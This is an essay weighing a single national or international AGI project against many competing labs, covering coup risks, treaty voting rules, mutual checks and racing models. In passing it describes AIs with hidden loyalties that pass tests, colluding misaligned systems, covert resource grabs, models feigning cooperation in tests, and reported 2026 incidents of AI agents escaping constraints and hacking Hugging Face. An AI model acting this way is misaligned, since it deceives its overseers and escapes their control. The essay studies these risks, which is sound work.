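They are more confident that a merger would concentrate power, although they do not know by how much. The single project would have more resources than any one company has now, and no competitors with both the expertise and the incentive to expose its misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best systems widely and cheaply, so everyone outside the project would have weaker AI. It would also grow closer to the government, because the president can pay more attention to one project than to each of five.

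### Why Hadshar and Davidson lean against merging

Their firmest conclusion is that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good. Their best guess, which they call very uncertain, is that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They think a government could get the benefits without centralising, by regulating several companies and helping all of them with security. They have seen no plan that would reliably stop a single project from ignoring its limits once it was powerful enough to do so.

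Hadshar and Davidson also list what would change their minds:

- The government can secure one project well enough, but cannot do this for several.
- Regulation is very unlikely to stop harmful racing between companies.
- China cannot speed up much in response, perhaps because it lacks chips.
- Someone designs a single project that reliably sells its services to others and cannot be turned into the instrument of a coup.
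- The danger from misaligned AI, or from the spread of weapons that could end the world, is large enough to outweigh the danger of concentrated power.
- Good versions of a single project turn out to be within reach, or the achievable versions of several projects turn out to be bad.
- Centralisation is going to happen anyway.

They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, which probably explains most of their disagreement with people who are more afraid of AI itself. Someone persuaded by Yudkowsky's argument in *AGI Ruin* would put it far higher, and might accept a substantial risk of dictatorship in return for a year of extra caution. That trade makes sense only if a year is enough to make the system safe, which Yudkowsky doubts.

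Hadshar and Davidson disagree with Aschenbrenner most directly about whether a government project is inevitable. Aschenbrenner believes some form of government project is certain, so people should start early and build a good one. Hadshar and Davidson agree that this would follow, but they don't think such a project is certain. Rising training costs will reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one, because two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train. Antitrust law also works against a monopoly. A government that wants control for national security can get much of it through defence contracts and partnerships with several firms. It could also stop one company from gaining a decisive lead, for instance by making it sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best.

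### How a single project could make a coup easier

A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, and could be stopped if enough of them refused. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, because a small group could give the work to AI systems and would need very few people to cooperate.

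This undermines one of Aschenbrenner's main reasons for trusting a government project. He relies on generals to refuse illegal orders, but their refusal matters only while the army depends on people. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner notes that a chief executive planning a coup would not need his employees' help, since AI would already be doing most of their jobs. The same would be true of a president or an official in charge of the national project.

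Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are particularly concerned that a few people might have exclusive access to the most capable systems, and so have the only AI that can plan a seizure of power, break into military networks or design new weapons. When several companies compete, each has a commercial reason to release its best system before a rival does, and a plotter at one company has to expect that others have similar systems. A single project could keep its best system to itself for years without losing customers to a competitor.

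They also worry about secret loyalties. A developer could train an AI to behave normally in every test while secretly serving one person. If that AI helped train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and a government might install them throughout its army and administration without knowing whom they served. The experts best able to find such a loyalty are those who build similar systems but don't answer to the same boss, and Hadshar and Davidson point out that a merger would leave fewer of them.

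A defender of merging can answer that any of five laboratories' chief executives might attempt a coup. Inspectors could also watch one project more closely than five. But a plotter in one of five laboratories would have to overcome the other four and a government that had its own forces and did not depend on the plotter for its AI. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) adds that a private company is less likely than a government project to end up ruling the world, because its own government starts with far more force, can monitor it and can take it over. No institution inside the country has those advantages over a project that the government itself runs.

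### A project that may only pre-train

Hadshar and Davidson sketch a project with as little power as possible. It would do only safety testing and pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. The country's largest training runs would all happen there, but the project would have to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell everyone else access.

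The firms would depend on the project for every new generation of models. If it stopped supplying them, or supplied worse models than it promised, they could not easily train a replacement, because the design leaves them no pre-training of their own. They could complain, sue and warn the public, which would help while courts and newspapers still had power over the project. But Hadshar and Davidson concede that these protections would be a matter of policy. Unlike a company competing for customers, a monopoly does not have to sell its services to survive. The project would sell them because a government ordered it to, and a later government could withdraw the order.

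The ban on later training is hard to police as well. A data centre that can pre-train a model can also adapt it, so inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing, not just that they were running. The project would also be allowed to keep a better model than the ones it shared. Both weaknesses would be smaller if the companies' own engineers could inspect the project and some of the companies kept enough chips to resume pre-training within a few months. The limits would then depend on more than the project's good behaviour, but part of the saving from pooling would be lost.

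### When the project becomes a government

The argument for an international project starts from a claim in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* that the first project to build AGI might become a world government without anyone having planned it. If alignment works, somebody has to decide what the AGI should do, and the obvious choice is to give the project's governing board final say. If a large enough intelligence explosion (rapid progress that begins when AI does most of the work of improving AI) follows, AGI soon leads to superintelligence. The project could then disarm other militaries, automate nearly the whole economy and stop anyone from building a rival system. The board would decide whether to give any of that power back.

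How likely this is depends on how fast the explosion is, how long it lasts and whether the project can manage without outside suppliers. Forethought says these are unknown, but it takes the possibility seriously enough to ask what sort of board would be best. It prefers several governments to one, so that if one turns authoritarian, the others can oppose it.

Forethought also prefers a coalition of democracies to a global democracy, partly because the United States would never agree to a global one. Its more controversial argument is that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens multiplies the number of people with a say by a hundred million, while going from there to all of humanity multiplies it by less than a hundred. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces,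 compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the coalition.

The calculation of how many people have a say counts everyone whom a member government formally represents, whether or not they could change what the project does. A coalition in which one president can outvote all the other members may give most of the hundreds of millions of people it formally represents very little control. The voting rules therefore matter more than the number of member countries.

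### The terms of an "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out the rules in detail, including a draft treaty. The author describes the note as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The proposal is modelled on Intelsat, which governments created in 1964 to run communications satellites. Intelsat began under temporary agreements that its members later renegotiated.

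The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the supply of chips. Taiwan would be left out of the founding group in the hope that China might join later. Other countries and large companies could buy shares, but the companies would get no votes.

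Members would promise not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations unless the project approved and inspectors verified that the model was not acquiring the ability to automate much of AI research. Countries that stayed outside but kept to the same limit and attacked no member would count as "in good standing". They would receive a share of the profits, access to some of the project's models and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. All other countries would lose their trade in AI and anything made with it.

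The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build AGI, and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they could otherwise afford. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks the greater ability to stop and start development would be worth it. Members would have to replace the arrangement within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

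The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares, the other eight founders 15 per cent together, countries in good standing 10 per cent, and later buyers the remaining 23 per cent. Since votes would be proportional to shares and most decisions would need a simple majority, the United States could make most decisions alone. Forethought thinks the United States would not agree otherwise, and relies on a stricter rule for major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to deploy it.

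The note gives two versions of that rule. In the main proposal, a major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five of the other eight. The draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes, which the United States might be able to reach alone. The 23 per cent would go on sale in stages. If only shares already owned count towards the total, the United States would hold 52 of 77, or 67.5 per cent, before the first sale, enough to take every major decision. The same would happen later if companies bought nearly all of the 23 per cent, since companies cannot vote.

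Enforcing the treaty is also a major decision. The other shareholders could never have more than 48 per cent between them, so under either version the United States could block a vote to enforce the treaty against it. It could also block the permanent arrangement meant to replace the temporary one. If the members failed to agree, nothing in the voting rules would remove control of the AGI from whoever was running it.

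The physical safeguards are therefore more important than the votes. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have switches to shut down the data centres. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock them. Forethought includes these measures in case the United States tries to take sole control after the project succeeds.

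Shared locks and shutdown switches would make betrayal harder at first. But a model needs usable weights to run, so once the founders have agreed to unlock them, the host country has a chance to copy them. Soldiers can also occupy a data centre and disconnect a switch. Even a working switch does nothing about copies running elsewhere or weapons the AI has already designed. And if any one of nine leaders can shut the project down, a foreign power that wants to stop it only has to frighten or bribe one of them.

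For some time, the members' dependence on each other would be the better protection. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japan and South Korea supply other essential parts of the industry. Forethought lists the threat to withhold such equipment among the reasons the United States might join at all. The threat weakens as the project stockpiles chips, and it ends if the project's AI can build a complete supply chain at home. A treaty that depends on this threat should therefore settle the permanent arrangement before AGI arrives, but the draft allows up to five years afterwards.

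Bringing in so many countries also weakens outside checks on the project. According to *AGI and World Government*, outsiders could restrain a project run by one state by threatening war or refusing to supply it with chip-making equipment. A coalition that included the whole supply chain would have fewer potential opponents and more force to use against them. The international design thus replaces some of these checks with checks between members, which is a bad trade if one member can outvote or overpower the rest.

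Forethought still tentatively considers an international project the most desirable feasible option. Compared with an American government project, it would restrain the leading country more. Compared with regulated private companies, it would race less but concentrate more power. A project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but the author thinks it is much less likely to happen and more likely to end in stalemate. The author favours centralisation more than Hadshar and Davidson do, but names the concentration of power as one of the main reasons to hesitate.

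### What the US government had done by late 2026

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump has ordered federal agencies to call all artificial intelligence "super intelligence" where the law allows, so the accord's name does not imply that anyone has built superintelligence in the usual sense. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, each company is to monitor its own models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an outside auditor and appoint an independent board committee to oversee all of this. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

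The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although its text says its measures could later become law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it also includes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards but remain separate competitors.

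Five days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members run the Federal Trade Commission, the government's personnel office and the Pentagon's research and engineering. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* says the Force answers directly to Trump and his chief of staff and has 120 days to write a report on the risks, the opportunities and the government's role. Counted from the announcement, that deadline would fall in early February 2027. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says the Force will not act as an AI research laboratory. In November, the Justice Department announced its own task force, which Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes as a way to coordinate prosecutions and protect American AI from misuse. None of these bodies is a national project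 to build superintelligence.

This is some evidence for Hadshar and Davidson's view that a government can become heavily involved without merging the laboratories. It does not yet refute Aschenbrenner, who expected the project to start between late 2026 and 2028. He also expected a frightening demonstration first, perhaps an AI that hacked important systems on its own. In July 2026, OpenAI's systems escaped their constraints and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the government did not take control of OpenAI in response. But Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would respond slowly, as it did with the atomic bomb. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in 1939, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941.

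The public argument in the autumn of 2026 was more about pace and rules than about who should own the laboratories. Jay Clayton, the new AI czar, rejected a pause because other countries would carry on, as KUNR reported in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). David Sacks, who held the post before him, supported the idea of a slowdown but told the companies to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a second essay on pacing AI development that set out what legislation should include, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI #197*. When each company slows down by itself, whoever does so first falls behind, which is the problem that merging is meant to solve.

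Clayton's reasons for refusing a pause also bear on what a national project would do with its lead. "The risk of not being first is high," he said in an interview reported in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026), arguing that being first would help the country deal with the dangers. An official with this view could still support slowing down once the lead is secure, but would find it hard to say when the lead is long enough. If the government merged the laboratories under such a policy, it might continue the same race with more chips.

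Events have also weakened one of Hadshar and Davidson's reasons for preferring several projects. They thought regulating racing between companies was feasible, but Congress had still passed no broad AI law when Clayton took the post. Failure to regulate is on their own list of reasons to move towards merging. But they also note that a good single project and good rules for several projects both depend on the US government doing its job well. A government that cannot agree on rules for six companies would have to write and obey much stricter rules for its own project.

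## The case for many systems that check one another

Supporters of a multipolar world would keep the six companies separate. They doubt that written limits can restrain a project that no outsider can resist, so they want outsiders to stay strong enough to notice misconduct and respond.

### Law, property and specialised services

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, gave an early version of this argument in a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*. He thinks people should worry less about whether future machines share human values and more about whether humans and machines obey the same law. People already live safely among strangers whose values they don't know, because most strangers respect property and contracts. Younger people could overpower the retired and take their savings, but this would damage the laws and banks that younger people need to deal with one another.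 Hanson expects machines that own property and trade with each other to have a similar reason to leave human property alone.

This protection lasts only while machines and people depend on the same law. If AI systems could write separate rules that protected only their own property, they could rob people without putting their own contracts at risk. Enforcement also requires a balance of power, since no court can enforce a judgment against a party stronger than everyone else combined.

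Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford, questioned whether superintelligence has to be an agent. His talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018) started from the AI systems that developers were building, which did particular tasks. His subsequent report, which Slate Star Codex discussed in *Book Review* (2019), describes superintelligence as a large collection of services. One might translate text, another might design circuits, and others might help develop new services. Together they could do whatever a single general agent could do, but none would need long-term goals of its own.

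Critics reply that a service capable of really difficult work would contain a general intelligence, and with it the whole alignment problem. Drexler answers that his argument about collusion, set out in *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022), does not assume any limit on intelligence. Suppose a developer asks one superintelligent system to design a factory and several others to look for dangers in the design. A hidden danger gets through only if every checker that notices it fails to report it. The developer can reward any checker that reports a danger, and a system trying to conspire cannot safely find out which of the others would join it. Collusion becomes harder if the checkers differ in training and knowledge, cannot communicate privately and keep no memory between tasks.

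Drexler has since argued for "open agencies", in which different AI systems play different roles and people make the important choices. A single company could set one up, so his argument supports having many AI systems but does not show that they should have many owners. Even if a company's AIs checked one another perfectly, the company could still use them to seize power.

### Defence without a protector

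Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, is more concerned with who holds power. According to Fortune (2023), he wrote his essay *My techno-optimism* in response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. The essay proposed "d/acc", which he restated in *d/acc* (2025) as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He argues that developers should speed up the technologies that make defence easier than attack, without giving more power to a central authority.

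Buterin thinks decentralized power and strong defence need each other. If power is widely spread but attack is easy, people live with a constant risk of catastrophe, or someone offers to protect them and then rules them permanently. If a central authority provides the defence, that authority may be the danger. He points out that research funded by major governments may have caused the COVID-19 pandemic. He also rejects relying on slower progress alone, because whoever cheats will get ahead.

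In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin applies this to *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. It describes a race that ends in 2030, when a misaligned AI releases biological weapons that spread quietly and kill nearly everyone. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though medicine in the same scenario cures cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with air filters, germ-killing lamps and sensors.

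Buterin estimates that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, telling people immediately that they are infected threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut it eighteenfold. Someone with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so that number would fall to between 0.7 and 1, and outbreaks would die out or barely continue. But Buterin's range for the total reduction is tenfold to twentyfold, and at tenfold each person with measles would still infect more than one other. The calculation also assumes that nearly everyone adopts all three measures.

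Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, recommend similar policies although they expect a very different future. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity did. They would rather build resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, than keep advanced AI in a few trusted hands. They argue that restricting AI would concentrate power, keep useful tools from defenders, and make society depend on the same few models, so that one flaw could affect everyone.

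Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, disputes the forecast. Its *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* argues against the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that people can control AI well enough without aligning it. If the critics are right, resilience could still be worth having, but there would be much less time to build it.

### How six systems could stop a cheat

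"Mutual checks" covers four mechanisms, which can succeed or fail separately. Suppose six companies run comparable systems, A to F, and each has a sixth of the world's AI computing power. System A begins to gather resources covertly so that it can overpower the other five. It rents chips through shell companies and pays for them with profits from online trading.

The other companies could deter A by threatening to retaliate, for example by refusing to trade with it or by disabling its data centres. For this to work, they must be able to tell who attacked them, their means of hitting back must survive the attack, and A must have something to lose. If A would gain everything by winning and lose its present share by failing, and it cares only about its average result, an attack pays whenever

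chance of success > A's present share of resources.

With a sixth of the resources, A would attack if it had more than a 17 per cent chance of winning, so equality alone is a weak deterrent. The threshold is higher if extra resources matter less to A the more it has. If quadrupling its resources only doubled their value to A, it would need a 41 per cent chance. A system that already held 80 per cent of all resources would need at least an 80 per cent chance. This fits Buterin's claim that a high probability of even partial failure would strongly discourage an AI that is already powerful.

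The others can retaliate only if they find out what A is doing. Company B has a commercial reason to look, because exposing A would win it customers. B's system might detect that several new firms are renting chips with money from the same accounts. Detection works only if the misconduct leaves traces outside A, other people can check the evidence, and someone is able to act on it.

If each of the five rivals has an independent 30 per cent chance of noticing within a month, the chance that at least one does is 83 per cent. If A bribes two of them to keep quiet, that chance falls to 66 per cent. If all five have the same blind spot, it falls to 30 per cent. Evidence on collusion and shared flaws therefore matters a great deal in judging how well this mechanism would work.

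Once B publishes what it has found, A's customers can move to another supplier. Suspicion is reason enough to cancel a contract, even without the proof needed to convict A in court. If customers leave, A has less money for chips and can reach fewer customers' computers. But customers can leave only if another system is nearly as good and they can take their data with them. Losing customers also does little to stop A if its trading profits cover its costs, or if it already owns what it needs.

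The remaining protection is defence. Systems B to F can search for weaknesses in banks, power stations and data centres and help the owners repair them before A attacks. This works even if nobody discovers what A is doing, because no attacker can use a weakness that has been repaired. It requires systems capable enough to find most of the weaknesses A could find, and owners who install the repairs in time.

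*My response to AI 2027* adds three conditions for such defences. Local authorities that the attacker does not control must run physical security. The attacker must be unable to hack every region's defences at once, and it must not control public information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. Buterin thinks the long-run balance in computer security strongly favours defenders, because developers can use AI to find bugs in their software before releasing it. He acknowledges that experts are usually less optimistic.

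### Which checks survive fast progress?

Buterin himself has doubted that rivals would stay close enough. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he explained that exponential growth preserves the ratio between competitors, while faster-than-exponential growth widens it. If the leader is six months ahead and capability doubles every six months, the leader is always twice as capable as the runner-up. If progress speeds up until capability doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader 64 times as capable.

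*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* gives reasons to expect a smaller gap, including diminishing returns to intelligence and physical limits on hardware. But someone who favours mutual checks also needs an answer in case these limits do not hold.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) accepted that a friendly rival could block any particular attack by preparing carefully. He feared that defenders six months behind would lose anyway, because the stronger AI would find a plan they had not considered or sabotage their preparations. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. At least one of them would still need an aligned system, and he expected the extra work of alignment to delay a company by more than three months.

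Tom Davidson replied that spreading new physical infrastructure and taking over the world would both take years, so a six-month delay seemed tolerable. His answer is more convincing for defences installed before an attack, such as air filters and securely written software, which keep working even if their owners fall far behind, as long as the attacker has found no way around them. Defences that engineers must invent after seeing an attack need a much smaller gap between attacker and defender.

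Deterrence can also survive for a while if the means of retaliation already exist and the leader cannot disable them. A company that still imports its chips has reason to fear an embargo, however clever its AI is. Detection holds up best for things that are hard to shrink or hide, such as data centres and their power supply. A harmful change to an AI's goals may leave no physical trace. Rivals would also need to agree beforehand on what happens when they find a violation, since a two-year court case would end too late if A needs only two months. Exit is the least reliable of the four. Most organisations cannot replace their software in a week, and a leader that no longer needs revenue may stop selling. Customers could keep a second supplier running at all times, but would have to pay for both.

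So the case can still hold if progress is fast, but only if most of the protection exists before the acceleration starts. Yudkowsky doubts that people will prepare. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, he asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that other AIs had encouraged.

Another objection applies at any speed. If several superintelligences are misaligned and none is aligned, Lukas Finnveden expects them to cooperate against humanity and divide what they win. One commenter suggested that a single AI might do better by siding with people, who could offer it 80 per cent of future resources, than by splitting those resources with other AIs. Another commenter replied that people could not verify or enforce such a deal. The four mechanisms can restrain a bad system only if enough of the other systems are willing to use them.

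In *d/acc*, Buterin accepts that powerful AI might arrive within about five years, too soon for defences to catch up. If he became convinced that legal liability was not enough, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips could be made to stop working unless they received a signature each week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. Any one body could halt industrial AI everywhere by withholding its signature, but it could not exempt particular chips, because the signatures would work for every chip or for none. This is a large concession to central control, though it would give the controllers only the power to halt AI, not an AI of their own.

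Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, now also supports spreading power across more companies and countries. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it proposed this in July 2026, along with requiring more transparency from laboratories, as part of a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. The delay would give defenders time they did not have in the *AI 2027* scenario.

### An AI designed as if it were alone

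If many AI systems are to share a world, developers have to build them for it. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that current methods do not prepare systems to do so. Developers train a model on fixed data and test it on fixed problems, but once the model is in use, people, institutions and other AIs change their behaviour because of it. Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean the process by which all these parties settle on arrangements that work well and avoid ones that work badly. They think an AI designed as if nothing would respond to it is unlikely to take part in this process successfully.

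One of their examples is a set of rival restaurant-booking systems that make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and the evening ends with empty tables in restaurants that are supposedly full. To put invented numbers on this, let x be the number of phantom bookings one system makes, in hundreds, and measure its gain in hundreds of seats:

gain on past data = 2x

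gain after restaurants react = 2x − x²/2

On past data, 400 phantom bookings look twice as good as 200, but in use 200 bookings gain 200 seats and 400 gain none. Trivedi and colleagues call a method self-undermining when a change that improves its performance in training worsens it in deployment. Here, that happens beyond 200 bookings. They show that this happens if other parties' reactions hurt the system and are strong enough, so it is not true of every use of AI.

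Trivedi and colleagues answer six objections. The first is that a group of interacting systems can fail in more ways than one well-aligned system. They reply that the single system must also work among people and institutions that adapt to it, and that nothing else is there to correct its mistakes. This reply is convincing for a system that needs other people's consent, but it applies less to a true singleton, which could force everyone to comply and so would not need to be good at cooperation. They also hold that imposing outcomes without consent is illegitimate, but that would restrain only a system whose controllers cared about legitimacy.

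Other critics expect competition to weed out uncooperative AIs. Trivedi and colleagues answer that this requires parties to deal with one another repeatedly and be able to identify and punish one another, whereas a company can retrain an AI or operate it through a shell company. They cite experiments in which AI pricing agents learned to keep prices high without being told to collude. Their argument and evidence support Hanson's emphasis on law more than a general faith in competition.

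One objection is that a more capable AI might predict how everyone will react. They reply that people also react to predictions, as traders do when they exploit a pattern until it disappears. This describes markets well when traders have similar abilities, but it is less clear that people could surprise a system that understood them far better than they understood it.

Trivedi and colleagues object to training cooperation directly, as developers already train models to be helpful. They say this teaches a model to satisfy a fixed set of human judgements, and that capable models have learned to appear cooperative in tests while pursuing other aims. They also argue against relying on existing laws, because an AI can search for gaps in rules faster than regulators can close them. They compare AI to cars, which became safer through seat belts and crumple zones as well as lawsuits.

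The last objection is that AI has not yet caused a catastrophic failure of coordination. The reply cites political polarisation and the 2010 Flash Crash, when automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in share prices, and adds that by the time a larger failure is undeniable, the technology may be too entrenched to change. These harms are real, but they fall far short of showing that a superintelligence would fail to cooperate.

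### What supporters would fund first

Defenders cannot use a comparable AI if nobody will sell it to them, so wide access is an early priority. Forethought recommends keeping frontier AI available to many parties and distributing data centres and chip production across democratic countries. Buterin thinks hostility to openly released models becomes more dangerous if safety depends on a balance of power, and Kokotajlo agrees. But Buterin does not think open release justifies accelerating the most advanced AI.

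Buterin argues that money for defence should go more to protecting potential victims, which he calls "armor the sheep", than to finding dangerous people, because a worldwide system for finding them could itself be captured. Kokotajlo replies that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since they cannot put everyone in body armour. Buterin would also consider making the owners of computers and other equipment liable if an AI hijacks that equipment to cause a catastrophe. This would give hospitals and cloud companies a financial reason to repair their systems before an attack.

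Audits would also have to change. Companies would need to give rivals' systems enough access to look for misconduct while protecting trade secrets, and to choose auditors trained differently from the system they inspect. Trivedi and colleagues recommend tests in which the other participants adapt to the AI. These tests would show how it behaves when someone tries to exploit it or catch it cheating.

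Antitrust authorities would try to keep several companies near the frontier by blocking mergers and exclusive chip deals. Kokotajlo warns that a misaligned AI might use its influence to bring about a merger to keep rivals from emerging. An authority reviewing such a merger would therefore need advice from systems that neither company controls.

AI agents also need somewhere to trade and settle disputes. Trivedi and colleagues suggest marketplaces with rules for bidding and reputation, and digital institutions that publish shared judgements of what agents have done. An agent that can return under a new name has no reputation to lose, so each would need a lasting identity and an owner who pays for the damage it causes. Agents that sign thousands of contracts an hour could not wait for an ordinary court to hear every dispute. Automated arbitrators could decide most cases and leave appeals to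 human judges, but an arbitrator running on the same model as one of the parties might share its faults or favour it.

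## The case that competition itself is the danger

Audits, automated courts and lasting identities for AI agents all cost money, and they slow down whoever adopts them first. Critics of competition doubt that rivals under heavy pressure would pay for them, and fear that a world of many AI systems could end very badly even if no single system took over.

People who make this case describe two mechanisms, racing and selection. In a race to build AI, a company that fears losing cuts its safety work and may release a disastrous system. Selection begins once AI is in wide use. Companies and governments that leave more decisions to AI grow faster than those that leave fewer, until people have little say in what happens. If developers could align their AI without falling behind, most of the danger from racing would disappear, but selection could continue even if every AI system did exactly what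 its owner asked.

### A race in which caution loses

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put racing into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each has to decide how careful to be. The model has four variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and an upper limit, µ.
- s is a team's safety level, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
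- e is the enmity between teams, from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

A team's score is its skill, c, minus its level of precaution, s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so only the winner's precautions matter. When µ, the upper limit on c, is large, skill counts for more than risk-taking, so a team gains little by being careless.

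Suppose there are two teams, µ is 1.5, enmity is 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning with an AI that works. If one team lowers its safety level to 0.99, its chance of winning rises to about 50.7 per cent, and its chance of winning with an AI that works rises to about 50.2 per cent. The other team has the same incentive. Each team can gain by cutting further until both reach 0.75, where neither can gain by changing its own level alone (a Nash equilibrium). The chance of disaster is then 25 per cent, and each team's chance of winning with an AI that works has fallen from 50 to 37.5 per cent.

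When teams know nobody's capability, the general rule is

safety level = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ is 1.5:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

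Less enmity always lowers the risk. More teams usually raise it, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

The race is more dangerous when every team knows everyone's capability, because the leader then bases its safety level on its lead over the second team. If enmity is 1, the leader's capability is 1.2 and the rival's is 0.9, the leader can set its safety level no higher than 0.3, since the rival could beat a more careful leader by dropping all its precautions. The chance of disaster is then 70 per cent. If the rival's capability were 0.3, the leader could raise its safety level to 0.9 and the chance would fall to 10 per cent.

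This is awkward for supporters of mutual checks, who want several companies to stay within a few months of one another, because a close race is the most dangerous kind in the model. AI companies today publish test results and can try out one another's products, so they are closer to full knowledge of one another's capabilities than to ignorance. But the model covers only knowledge of capability, and leaves out the possibility that rivals could reassure one another by showing how careful they are.

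It also assumes that the first AI determines the outcome, that caution never helps a team win, and that no regulator oversees the teams. If customers avoided unsafe products, or a second company's AI could contain the first company's accident, the risk would be lower. The percentages illustrate how incentives work and don't estimate how likely a real disaster is.

### How the laboratories behaved in 2026

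If the racing claim is right, we should expect companies to give up precautions when a rival is close behind. Anthropic did something very similar in February 2026, when it withdrew a pledge to stop developing AI if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new policy, the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In the model, too, a leader that knows its rivals' capabilities takes only as much care as its lead allows.

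OpenAI's conduct later in the year counts against at least the simplest form of the claim, because a company that cared only about speed would not have paused training or shelved a model. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. It stopped training its most capable models again in September, after further incidents. Then it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably keep to its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

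But OpenAI was responding to failures it had already seen, some of them public and embarrassing. A model that exceeds its authority is also hard to sell. thezvi noted in a weekly round-up that OpenAI had released a successor, Astra 6.2, by late November, so the shelved release did not keep it out of the market for long. The pauses show that a leading company can stop for weeks when something goes visibly wrong, but nobody has yet seen one stop for a year because of a danger that only its own researchers can detect.

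In the autumn, a public letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and an essay by Dario Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate their pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic promised to admit the evaluators whatever its rivals did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. His promise is evidence against the racing claim, because a safety measure spread from one competitor to another. But the rest of the proposal supports the claim, because Amodei relied on coordination for slowing down, which would set a company back much more than admitting evaluators.

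Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions another possible motive, that company leaders want to slow down because they have spent huge sums on a race nobody can win. Even if this is true, it supports part of the racing claim, because a company that wanted to spend less could do so today if it did not fear its rivals.

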